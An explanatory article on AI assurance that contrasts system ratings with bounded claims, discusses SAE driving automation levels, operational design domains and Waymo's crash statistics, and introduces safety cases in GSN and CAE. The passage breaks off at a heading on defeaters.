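# Bounded Claims and System Ratings in AI Assurance

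## What a system rating says and what a bounded claim says

Assurance means giving people outside a project justified confidence in a stated property of a system. These people usually cannot test the system themselves. A hospital buying an AI product and the regulator that lets the hospital use it must both decide whether to rely on it. They depend on what someone else found and how that person wrote it down.

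Assurance findings are commonly written as either system ratings or bounded claims. A system rating is a single level, grade or certificate attached to a whole system or product, such as "certified safe". The most formal kind is a certificate, which NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government policy paper, describes as an independent body's declaration that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. A bounded claim is a statement that a named version has a named property, to a stated threshold, under stated conditions and for a stated period. An example is "Version 4.1 makes a serious error in at most one letter in a thousand on adult wards, until next March."

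Either can lead to overgeneralized trust, which means relying on a system in conditions, or for properties, that the evidence did not cover. Readers can make this mistake even when the evidence is good.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system to work properly. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as the limits within which someone can argue for safe deployment. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property in a given setting. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case.

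### The parts of a bounded claim

The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), states, "By definition, assurance is about a claim." It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about that value, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. The duration and conditions can also be uncertain.

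A claim about an AI system should also specify the version, because developers often change models, prompts and tools. It should specify the users too, because a system that works for cooperative users may fail against someone trying to break it. *R-BED* (2026), an evaluation scheme proposed by independent researcher Vishal Kumar Srivastava, lets an assessor mark a claim "Supported (bounded)" only for a specified population, set of versions, time window and set of conditions. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, has a similar list and adds the test method and the workload.

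Put together, a full claim has seven parts. The right-hand column fills them in for an invented product that drafts hospital discharge letters.

| Part | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact configuration, including prompts and tools | Model 4.1 with the March prompt and read-only access to ward notes |
| Property | What counts as a failure | A serious error in the draft, meaning one that could change the patient's treatment |
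| Threshold | The worst value the claim allows | One draft in 1,000 |
| Conditions | The setting and the inputs | Adult wards, stays of up to two weeks |
| Users or attackers covered | Whose behaviour the tests represent | Ward doctors; nobody planting false text in the notes |
| Expiry | When the evidence lapses | After twelve months, or at any change of model |
| Confidence | How sure the testers are of the number | 95% |

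The threshold has to be set before the test is run. Otherwise a developer can look at the score and then declare it good enough. Bogen (2025) recommends setting the threshold first in *Assessing AI*, a survey of auditing methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Srivastava makes it a rule.

Besides an expiry date, a claim has validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for the conclusion to remain in force. The most common is that nobody has replaced the model. Under Srivastava's default settings, a major change to a component on which a piece of evidence critically depends invalidates that evidence. The claim then returns to "Unresolved", which Srivastava distinguishes from "safe". A major change to a peripheral component triggers only a review. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

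### Three readings of "level 3"

Suppose a brochure for the letter-drafting product has "Level 3" printed on the front. That level could measure at least three things.

A hazard level measures how dangerous the system could be, so a 3 is worse than a 2. A safeguard level measures how strong the protections are, so a higher number is better. An assurance level measures how sure the assessor is. A high assurance level is neither good nor bad news about the product, because an assessor can be extremely sure that something is defective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes assurance levels for audits of AI companies.

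This confusion can easily arise even within one careful document. Srivastava rates consequences from 1 to 4, controls from L0 to L3, and the independence of whoever produced the evidence from I0 to I3. A 3 for consequences means the second-worst class of harm. L3 means that an independent party has verified the evidence that a control works, and I3 means that the evidence came from an outsider with no commercial stake in the result. The L scale grades how well somebody has shown that a control works, so it falls somewhere between a safeguard level and an assurance level. Srivastava keeps the scales separate and refuses to add them up, but a reader who sees only a "3" in a press release cannot tell which scale it comes from.

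Other schemes put different quantities on one scale. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the assessor gives a system one overall grade from 1 to 4, set by the weakest stage of its life cycle. Grade 1 means that the assessor did not get enough access to evaluate the system. Grade 2 means that access was adequate and the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. A developer can therefore raise a system's grade from 1 to 2 by giving the assessor enough access, without changing the product. The weakest-stage rule usefully stops good stages from offsetting a bad one, but it also loses information, since a system with one stage at 3 and the rest at 4 gets the same grade as a system with every stage at 3.

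NHS England has a tool that drafts discharge summaries, in use at one London hospital trust. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, a news report from a medical publisher, describes it as "a Class I medical device". Class I is the lowest risk class in device regulation, so the label describes the tool's hazard level and not the quality of its summaries, although a patient could understandably take it to mean "first class". In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable tool at a Dutch hospital and concluded that it did not count as a medical device under European rules.

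### System or claim, number or prose

A grade can apply to a system or to a claim, and an author can express either kind of grade in figures or in words. People tend to confuse these two distinctions by picturing a rating as a number and a claim as a paragraph.

An assessment can be numerical or verbal, and it can be about a system or a claim. All four combinations exist. A grade of 2 out of 4 is a number about a system, while "This product is safe" is a verbal statement about a system and is equally unbounded. An error rate below 0.1% on adult wards is a number about a claim, and "Supported (bounded)" is a verbal grade on a claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE also has a numerical-sounding grade for claims, the integrity level, which it defines as the degree of confidence that a system meets one particular claim about reducing risk.

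A reform that replaces numbers with sentences will not reduce overgeneralized trust if the sentences still describe the whole product. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), a university news item about a pilot with 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit, describes the tool's output as "safe with rare errors". Further down, it reports that feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%. Both descriptions may be fair, since most of the errors were minor and nobody reported severe harm, but a reader who saw only the phrase "safe with rare errors" would not guess these figures.

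### An invented example: discharge letters

A hypothetical letter-drafting product shows how much a correct number can mislead. A model drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, and a clinician signs each one. Before launch, reviewers check 3,000 drafts against the patients' records and find no serious errors.

They cannot conclude that the error rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance that *n* drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

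(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 drafts, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

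The rule requires many clean trials. According to Srivastava, it takes 29 to get the bound below 10%, 299 to get it below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. In the example, a single serious error among the 3,000 drafts would raise the bound to about 0.16%, above the claim's threshold.

It also depends on the drafts being independent of one another, the reviewers catching every serious error, and future letters resembling the tested ones. Even under the tested conditions, the 0.1% bound applies to the mixture of wards, not to each ward separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, applies the rule of three to each subgroup separately. By that method, if 150 of the 3,000 drafts came from the stroke ward, the bound for that ward is 2%.

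Now let the hospital switch the product on everywhere. Say that 10% of real use falls outside the tested conditions, on children's wards or after very long stays, and that 5% of those drafts contain a serious error. Taking the full 0.1% for the rest, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

That is about six times the figure in the claim. The claim is still true, because it covered only adult wards and shorter stays. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, so more testing of the original kind would barely lower it. Ten times as many clean drafts from the same wards would bring the total down to about 0.51%.

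Over 100,000 letters, a serious error rate of 0.1% means 100 errors, and a rate of 0.59% means 590. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures: real queries differ from test queries, and there are often orders of magnitude more real queries.

Better statistics can close part of the gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that bounds the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A developer can check the bound repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. The basic version assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as real use. An extension drops that assumption where the testers know how the two differ, so it would not cover use in a children's ward that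 nobody had anticipated.

The Dutch study shows the same issues with real letters. In one week of April 2025 the hospital discharged 1,065 patients, 300 of whom had a finalised letter written by a physician. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 of those letters with versions written by a language model. Both reviewers trusted the model's version in 85.3% of cases, and both rejected it in 3.1%. They spotted no hallucinations, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. However, they worked without the full patient records, so they could have missed a plausible fabrication. The researchers also switched off editing for the test, whereas in live use clinicians must review and edit each draft.

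The effect of that last difference is hard to judge. Editing should remove errors, but in Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, Anna Steere, head of the group Understanding Data, warned of the NHS tool that mistakes could slip through if clinicians over-rely on AI and stop checking. "A clinician signs each letter" is itself a condition that can stop being true without anyone noticing.

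### The case for each form

Ratings still have advantages. A hospital with forty products on its shortlist will not read forty assurance cases, but it can compare forty ratings. NTIA notes that a rigorous voluntary certificate could help buyers navigate the market and push vendors to compete on trustworthiness. A mandatory one, it notes, amounts to a licence, which raises the concern that licences favour established companies. The law also needs a clear criterion for when a duty applies, and "products above level 2 need approval" is easier to apply than a forty-page argument. Bogen makes the related point that tests against a defined metric are easy to compare and can be used to control entry to a market.

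A system rating is brief, but it leaves out detail. *AI-GRACE* points out that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. Even the accurate overall failure rate of 0.59% doesn't show the 5% failure rate among the patients outside the tested conditions.

A bounded claim lets readers see what it doesn't cover. If the claim says "adult wards", the hospital can see that its children's ward is excluded. But someone has to check, and has to know what share of real letters falls outside the claim. Claims are also hard to compare when two vendors choose different wards and define a serious error differently. Worse, a vendor can choose limits narrow enough to pass, and the resulting claim can be precise and true but irrelevant to the hospital. Bogen warns that a narrow scope also restricts which harms an assessor can find in the first place.

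It is not clear how to write the claim for the most general AI systems. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute, lists open problems including how to specify the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument and how far evaluations generalise.

Whether system ratings or bounded claims better keep trust within what the evidence supports should therefore be checked against actual cases, from cars to AI companies. Four questions are the most useful for this. Did the assessor grade the hazard, the safeguards or the strength of the evidence, and did the grade cover a whole system or one claim? Who set the grade's limits? Were those limits still stated when the grade appeared on a label, in a headline or in a statute? What did readers infer from the grade?

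## Driving automation levels and the operational design domain

The best-known numbered scale for an AI system is the one for cars, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, who usually call it J3016. SAE first issued the standard in January 2014, taking most of the levels from a German government research institute and adding Level 5. The current edition dates from April 2021. SAE's announcement, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support among the main changes.

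The scale describes who drives, but its critics argue that people misread it as a rating of how advanced or safe the car is.

### How the levels divide the driving

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or the route. A separate job, the fallback, begins when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. A feature's level depends on whether the driver or the system does each part.

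| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Limited to an ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Yes |
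| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

At Level 2, a car may steer and hold its speed for long periods, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road and correct the car without waiting for an alert. At Level 3, that person may stop watching the road but must take over when an alert sounds. At Level 4, the person is a passenger and can sleep, because the car must handle its own failures.

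SAE International applies the levels to individual features, not to vehicles. One car could offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has engaged. It would be misleading to call a family car "a Level 4 car" if it can only park itself. The phrase makes more sense for a driverless shuttle, which has only one feature.

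### Why a level is not a safety score

Manufacturers set the levels of their own features. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured" because, it says, no practical set of tests could verify them. It treats a level as a statement of what the designers intended, so poor performance does not change it. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even after it meets a road it can't handle. If the standby driver of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the driver is still responsible for taking over. SAE adds that the levels imply no judgement about performance and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

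The driving levels fall outside the three scales in the previous section because they record how duties are divided between the person and the car, not hazard, safeguards or an assessor's confidence. People need to know the division, for instance to tell whether sleeping is allowed, but it doesn't show how well the car performs its share.

SAE gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on enclosed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. These shuttles count as Level 4, but a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

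Two systems at the same level can also differ widely in safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

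Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also has a Level 4 system. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. Autoware's rate is about 3,000 per million miles, more than 500 times Waymo's. This comparison is rough because track and simulated miles differ from street miles and the two counts may define a crash differently, but only a very large correction would make the two rates similar.

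### Specifying, monitoring and leaving the domain

SAE International states that accurately describing a feature requires both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), except at Levels 0 and 5. SAE calls this combination a usage specification. An example is "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centers."

An ODD can limit the type of road, speed, weather, light, traffic, location and state of the lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts from a sea port by day and takes them along a fixed route to a depot 30 miles away. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables that ODD includes, and every variable has to be within its limits at once. A feature designed for fair weather is outside its ODD in a downpour, even on the right freeway at the right speed.

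Level 5 is the only level of automation with no such limits. A Level 5 car must be able to drive any road in its region that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm, and it may be restricted to the United States if the reason is legal rather than technical.

Companies also need shared terms for these limits, or one manufacturer will call "light rain" what another calls "heavy rain". The British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provide a common list of conditions under three headings. Scenery includes the kind of road, its junctions and its markings. Environmental conditions include weather, light, and airborne matter such as smoke or dust. Dynamic elements include the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Engineers can make such a list because they know what roads and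 weather consist of. A similar list of everything a user might ask a language model would be harder to make.

Either the driver or the system has to notice when a limit of the ODD is near. At Levels 3 and 4, the system monitors its ODD and does not engage outside it. At Levels 1 and 2, J3016 leaves the driver to judge whether using the feature is appropriate. So the features that depend most on human attention may also depend on the driver remembering limits that the manufacturer might have explained only in the owner's manual.

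An automated driving feature can keep driving after it crosses a limit of its operational design domain. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs clear lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the car can follow a digital map or the vehicle ahead. If they stay faded for longer, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so.

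A Level 4 car can't count on anyone responding to a request to take over, so it has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. It might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and summon help, or it might just stop in its lane. "Minimal" therefore means the least risk available in the circumstances, which could still be considerable on a fast road. The vehicle may also have a cruder backup that stops it wherever it is if a catastrophic fault disables the automated system. SAE's levels don't cover that backup.

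### From a domain to a safety case

An ODD supplies the conditions of a bounded claim and little else. For example, "designed for freeways in daylight" includes no threshold and no evidence that the design works. Manufacturers write their own ODDs, and SAE International notes that they may set the limits for business reasons as well as technical ones.

Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, a developer writes a safety case for the vehicle in its stated operational design domain (ODD). The developer has to define the ODD, argue that the risks inside it are acceptable, and explain how the vehicle detects that it is leaving the ODD and what it does next. The developer also has to choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show during service if a claim in the argument is no longer true. If the developer later extends the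 ODD to include rain, the old argument no longer covers the product, and the developer must find evidence about rain.

UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so two vehicles could both conform and have quite different safety records. A buyer who knew only that a vehicle "meets UL 4600" would have a label that doesn't show how safe the vehicle is. The useful information is in the safety case, including its limits.

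### What the critics object to

In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer and the main author of UL 4600, criticizes Level 2 for covering both a car that keeps its lane on a highway and a car that drives itself through city intersections while a person supervises. Companies market the more ambitious kind as "Level 2+", although SAE forbids fractional or qualified levels. Koopman proposes defining a feature as Level 2+ if it meets the requirements for Level 2 and can also turn at an intersection or use an interchange. Regulators would then treat it like Level 3.

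The reason is complacency. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. A car that drives well for hours and then suddenly pulls out in front of oncoming traffic gives its driver almost no time to react. Koopman thinks such a car should keep itself safe for perhaps 10 or 30 seconds while the driver re-engages, which is closer to what Level 3 requires. In a 2022 post on the same site, Koopman argued that more reliable automation can reduce overall safety once drivers stop paying attention. If so, safety doesn't rise steadily with the automation level.

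Koopman would prefer to drop the levels and describe vehicles by what the person has to do. A version for lawmakers, developed with the law professor William Widen, has four modes. In conventional mode, a person drives, perhaps with some assistance. In supervisory mode, the car steers and a person watches over it. In autonomous mode, nobody aboard has to drive, and in testing mode, a test driver oversees a system still in development. "Supervisory" is a better instruction to a driver than "Level 2" because it describes the driver's duty. It doesn't specify where the feature works or how often it crashes, so a mode needs an ODD and a safety case as much as a level does.

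*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, criticizes the levels' names, from "partial" to "full driving automation", for referring only to what the machine can do. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver, whether or not it makes a sensible job for a person. At Level 2 the driver's job is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep that up for long. The article opens with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier with its Autopilot feature in use. Tesla blamed inattention. The researchers reply that decades of evidence would lead a designer to expect inattention, and that a designer can be liable for a foreseeable accident.

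In Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving car, objects that consecutive numbers suggest a progression from driver assistance to driverless cars. Products didn't arrive in that order. The first on sale was a low-speed shuttle that would count as Level 4, followed by Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot and later a traffic-jam feature that Audi described as Level 3.

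Templeton argues that the automation levels lead people to make two opposite mistakes. Tesla drivers think they have "almost a robocar" and relax, while other people hear about Tesla crashes and conclude that driverless taxis are dangerous, although the technology is quite different. Templeton wants official documents to treat driver assistance and driverless cars as separate categories. Driverless cars would then be sorted by where they operate, such as highways, fast city streets and slow city streets, with further categories for snow or crowds, so the name of each category would describe the ODD.

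None of these three critics measured how people interpret the levels. Huang's death is evidence that supervising automation is dangerous, but a driver can become complacent without having heard of J3016, and buyers are more likely to know a brand name such as Autopilot. Templeton claims only that the levels played a small role in the deaths. The *Communications* article cites a survey of 1,212 owners about their willingness to look away from the road, but experiments on feature names are a better test of how wording affects people. The critics' case is stronger for designers and legislators, who use the levels directly.

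### Does the fault lie with the scale?

Defenders of the levels can reply that J3016 is a taxonomy and should not be blamed for misleading advertising. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, takes roughly this view, presenting J3016 as a shared vocabulary that helped engineers learn from one another and later grew to recognise the human roles in driving automation. The text of the standard gives this reply a lot of support. SAE rules out reading the levels as a ranking, a test result or a safety judgement, and it discourages the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" as vague.

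I think that reply only half works, because SAE also invites the wider uses. 

SAE International intends the levels to help settle questions of scope in laws and regulations, among other purposes, and wants the document to be useful in the media and public discourse. A disclaimer on page 36 says that the numbers imply no hierarchy, but this is hard to reconcile with SAE's description of its changes to the German levels as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". People who read "Level 4" in a headline will probably not have seen the disclaimer.

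Using the levels in law also creates a bad incentive. According to Communications of the ACM, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. A manufacturer assigns its own level, and no test can prove that level wrong, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to call its feature Level 2. Koopman lists this abuse among carmakers' likely strategies. SAE tries to block one version of it by stating that a prototype designed for Level 4 does not become Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising. But that rule depends on the designers' intentions, which outsiders can't easily check.

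Regulators can write rules for automated driving without using SAE levels. Koopman notes with approval that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, does not mention them. The regulation was conceived mainly for slow traffic jams, where a car can stop before it is likely to hit anything. Such a rule sets requirements for a function under a set of conditions.

### Waymo's crash comparison

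Waymo publishes figures that come much closer to a bounded claim. It compares the crash rate of its cars operating without a human driver with the crash rate of people driving in the same areas. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, only on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's analysts restrict it to passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to districts where Waymo drives more. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. They count Waymo's own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

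The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate before the human benchmark.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Any injury: Waymo / human | Serious injury or death: Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
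| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 82% figure combines city results that range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, but readers can calculate approximate ones from the published totals. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, a difference of 55, which means about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The exact Poisson 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, about 183 against an expected 1,024, the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Both calculations assume the benchmark has no error.

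Atlanta's "100% fewer" serious crashes is based on zero in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet with the same serious crash rate as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of recording none over that distance. Los Angeles also had zero serious crashes, but over nearly eight times the miles. The upper bound there is 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15, so the result does show an improvement.

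Waymo has generally been careful about limited data. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) declined to compare its performance in Atlanta and Mountain View with that of human drivers because it had too few miles there, and Waymo (2026) announced the first Atlanta comparison only in June 2026. Waymo also stopped comparing crashes that involved any property damage or injury after the federal regulator changed which minor crashes companies must report in June 2025. No human data followed the new rule, so the comparison no longer met one of its validity conditions.

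The intervals do not capture all the uncertainty. The correction for unreported injury crashes is a national estimate, and the true figure may differ by city. If the correction divides the police figure by 0.68, removing it would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it uses crash reports filed with the regulator, publishes the data for others to check, and has put its methods through peer review. Insurance records also show a reduction. Jang cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers.

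Of the seven parts of a full claim, the comparison is strong on the property, the conditions and the confidence. It is weak on the version, because it pools every software release since the service began, and it has no expiry date. Waymo says a separate safety case, prepared before each release, has to establish whether the system is "safe enough". It also says its vehicles haven't driven far enough to support conclusions about deaths alone.

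Even a carefully limited result can lose its limits when others report it. Quartz (2026), reporting the previous update, said the comparison was with humans "traveling identical routes", but the benchmark covers all passenger vehicles in the same counties, adjusted for district. Quartz did mention another limit, that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

### A new city, a freeway, a snowstorm

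Jang tried to estimate for insurers what Waymo's crash rate would be in cities where it has no record, using a statistical model that gives more weight to existing cities the more they resemble the new one. For Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. These figures include crashes of every severity that companies must report, so they aren't comparable to the injury rates above. The model's central estimates look too low, since all of them fall below the rate in every city Waymo already serves. The width of the interval is more informative, because it reflects how little can be inferred about a fifth city from only four, whose observed rates already differed by a factor of 3.5.

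Waymo argues instead that good results build confidence in its process for deciding when a release is ready, and that the same process should work in new areas. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about the company's process, and each new city tests it. The results in Atlanta support the claim. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes there against an expected 55, a difference far too large to be explained by luck. Similar results in several cities would justify more trust in the next one, especially if those cities differed in layout and climate.

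The results carry over less well to freeways. Waymo has limited freeway mileage and leaves it out of the comparison. Freeways also have a different mix of crashes. About 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided, relative to the benchmark, were collisions with other vehicles at intersections or collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, all uncommon on freeways. Its advantage was much smaller, at 48%, in front-to-rear collisions, which do happen on freeways and at higher speeds. Waymo may well be safer than people on freeways too, but the 82% figure doesn't show by how much.

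Waymo notes that none of the cities in the comparison gets appreciable snowfall, so neither its own miles nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. A driverless taxi in a snowy city would still be Level 4, and its ODD might well include snow, but its passengers could learn very little from these 271 million miles about how it handles an icy junction.

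## Assurance cases and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Developers who follow UL 4600 write a safety case for their vehicle, and engineers in other industries have written similar arguments for decades. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of British disasters: the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, the 1974 explosion at a factory in Flixborough and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Rail, nuclear, medical and defence engineers use safety cases today.

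In principle, an assurance case is limited to a particular use and setting. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it as an argument that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The environment belongs in the definition because harm happens there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

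An assurance case is therefore a set of bounded claims and the reasoning that connects them, which should make it hard to trust beyond what the claims cover. Yet the people who relied on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, thought a fire hazard was under control when nobody had properly assessed it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram an argument, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. It has six main elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals beneath it. A solution points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Context defines a term or describes the setting in which a claim applies, and a justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of strategy. *Model Elements in GSN*, a guide from the software maker Astah, describes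 an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard, a safety consultancy that also makes GSN software, adds that an assumption can mark a question that somebody else has to answer.

Tim Kelly of the University of York devised the usual method for building the diagram. The writer (1) states a goal, (2) defines its terms, (3) picks a strategy, (4) defines the strategy's terms and (5) writes the sub-goals. The writer repeats these steps for each sub-goal until reaching sub-goals that evidence can support directly, then (6) cites that evidence.

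Hawkins works through the method for an insulin pump. The top goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". One context element identifies the pump by its design document, another cites the user's guide for the meaning of "routine use", and a third defines "adequately safe" as having reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address each hazard in the hazard log, the project's running list of dangers. The log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and each has its own sub-goal.

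The table below does the same for the invented discharge-letter product, whose reviewers found no serious errors in 3,000 drafts.

| Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | On adult wards, for stays of up to two weeks, at most one draft in 1,000 from version 4.1 contains a serious error, until next March | Top of the argument |
| Context 1 | Version 4.1 means Model 4.1 with the March prompt and read-only access to ward notes | Goal 1 |
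| Context 2 | A serious error is one that could change the patient's treatment | Goal 1 |
| Assumption 1 | Nobody plants false text in the ward notes | Goal 1 |
| Strategy 1 | Argue over each step between the test result and next year's letters | Goal 1 |
| Justification 1 | If any one of these steps fails, a clean test does not support Goal 1 | Strategy 1 |
| Goal 2 | A clean run of 3,000 drafts puts the error rate at or below 0.1% | Strategy 1 |
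| Solution 1 | Report of the review | Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 | The reviewers catch serious errors when there are any | Strategy 1 |
| Solution 2 | Trial in which testers planted errors for the reviewers to find | Goal 3 |
| Goal 4 | The sampled drafts resemble those the wards will need over the year | Strategy 1 |
| Solution 3 | Comparison of the sample with a full year of admissions | Goal 4 |
| Goal 5 | The wards run the same configuration that the reviewers tested | Strategy 1 |
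| Solution 4 | Log of changes to the model, prompt and tools | Goal 5 |
| Goal 6 | The software refuses to draft letters for patients outside the limits | Strategy 1 |
| Solution 5 | Test of the access controls | Goal 6 |

The limits are spread across the wording of Goal 1, the two context elements and the assumption. If a manager copies only Goal 1 onto a slide, the audience will see the wards, the length of stay and the date, but not the definition of a serious error or the assumption about planted text. Hawkins's pump argument would lose more, because the only limit in its top goal is "routine use" and the details are in another document. Authors can reduce this loss by writing the most important limits into the top goal, even if that makes the sentence ugly.

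### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three basic elements: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques, and most arguments can be translated from one to the other.

GSN and CAE differ in how much reasoning the author has to write down. In the GSN table, Goal 2 connects directly to the review report, and the reader has to work out why 3,000 clean drafts support a figure of 0.1%. In CAE, the author would put an argument between them: if the true rate were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 clean drafts would happen less than 5% of the time. The author can then attach a side-claim, a condition the argument needs, which here would be that the drafts are independent of one another. A reader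 who knows that one doctor's badly written notes produced 400 of the drafts can see which statement to dispute.

### Defeaters

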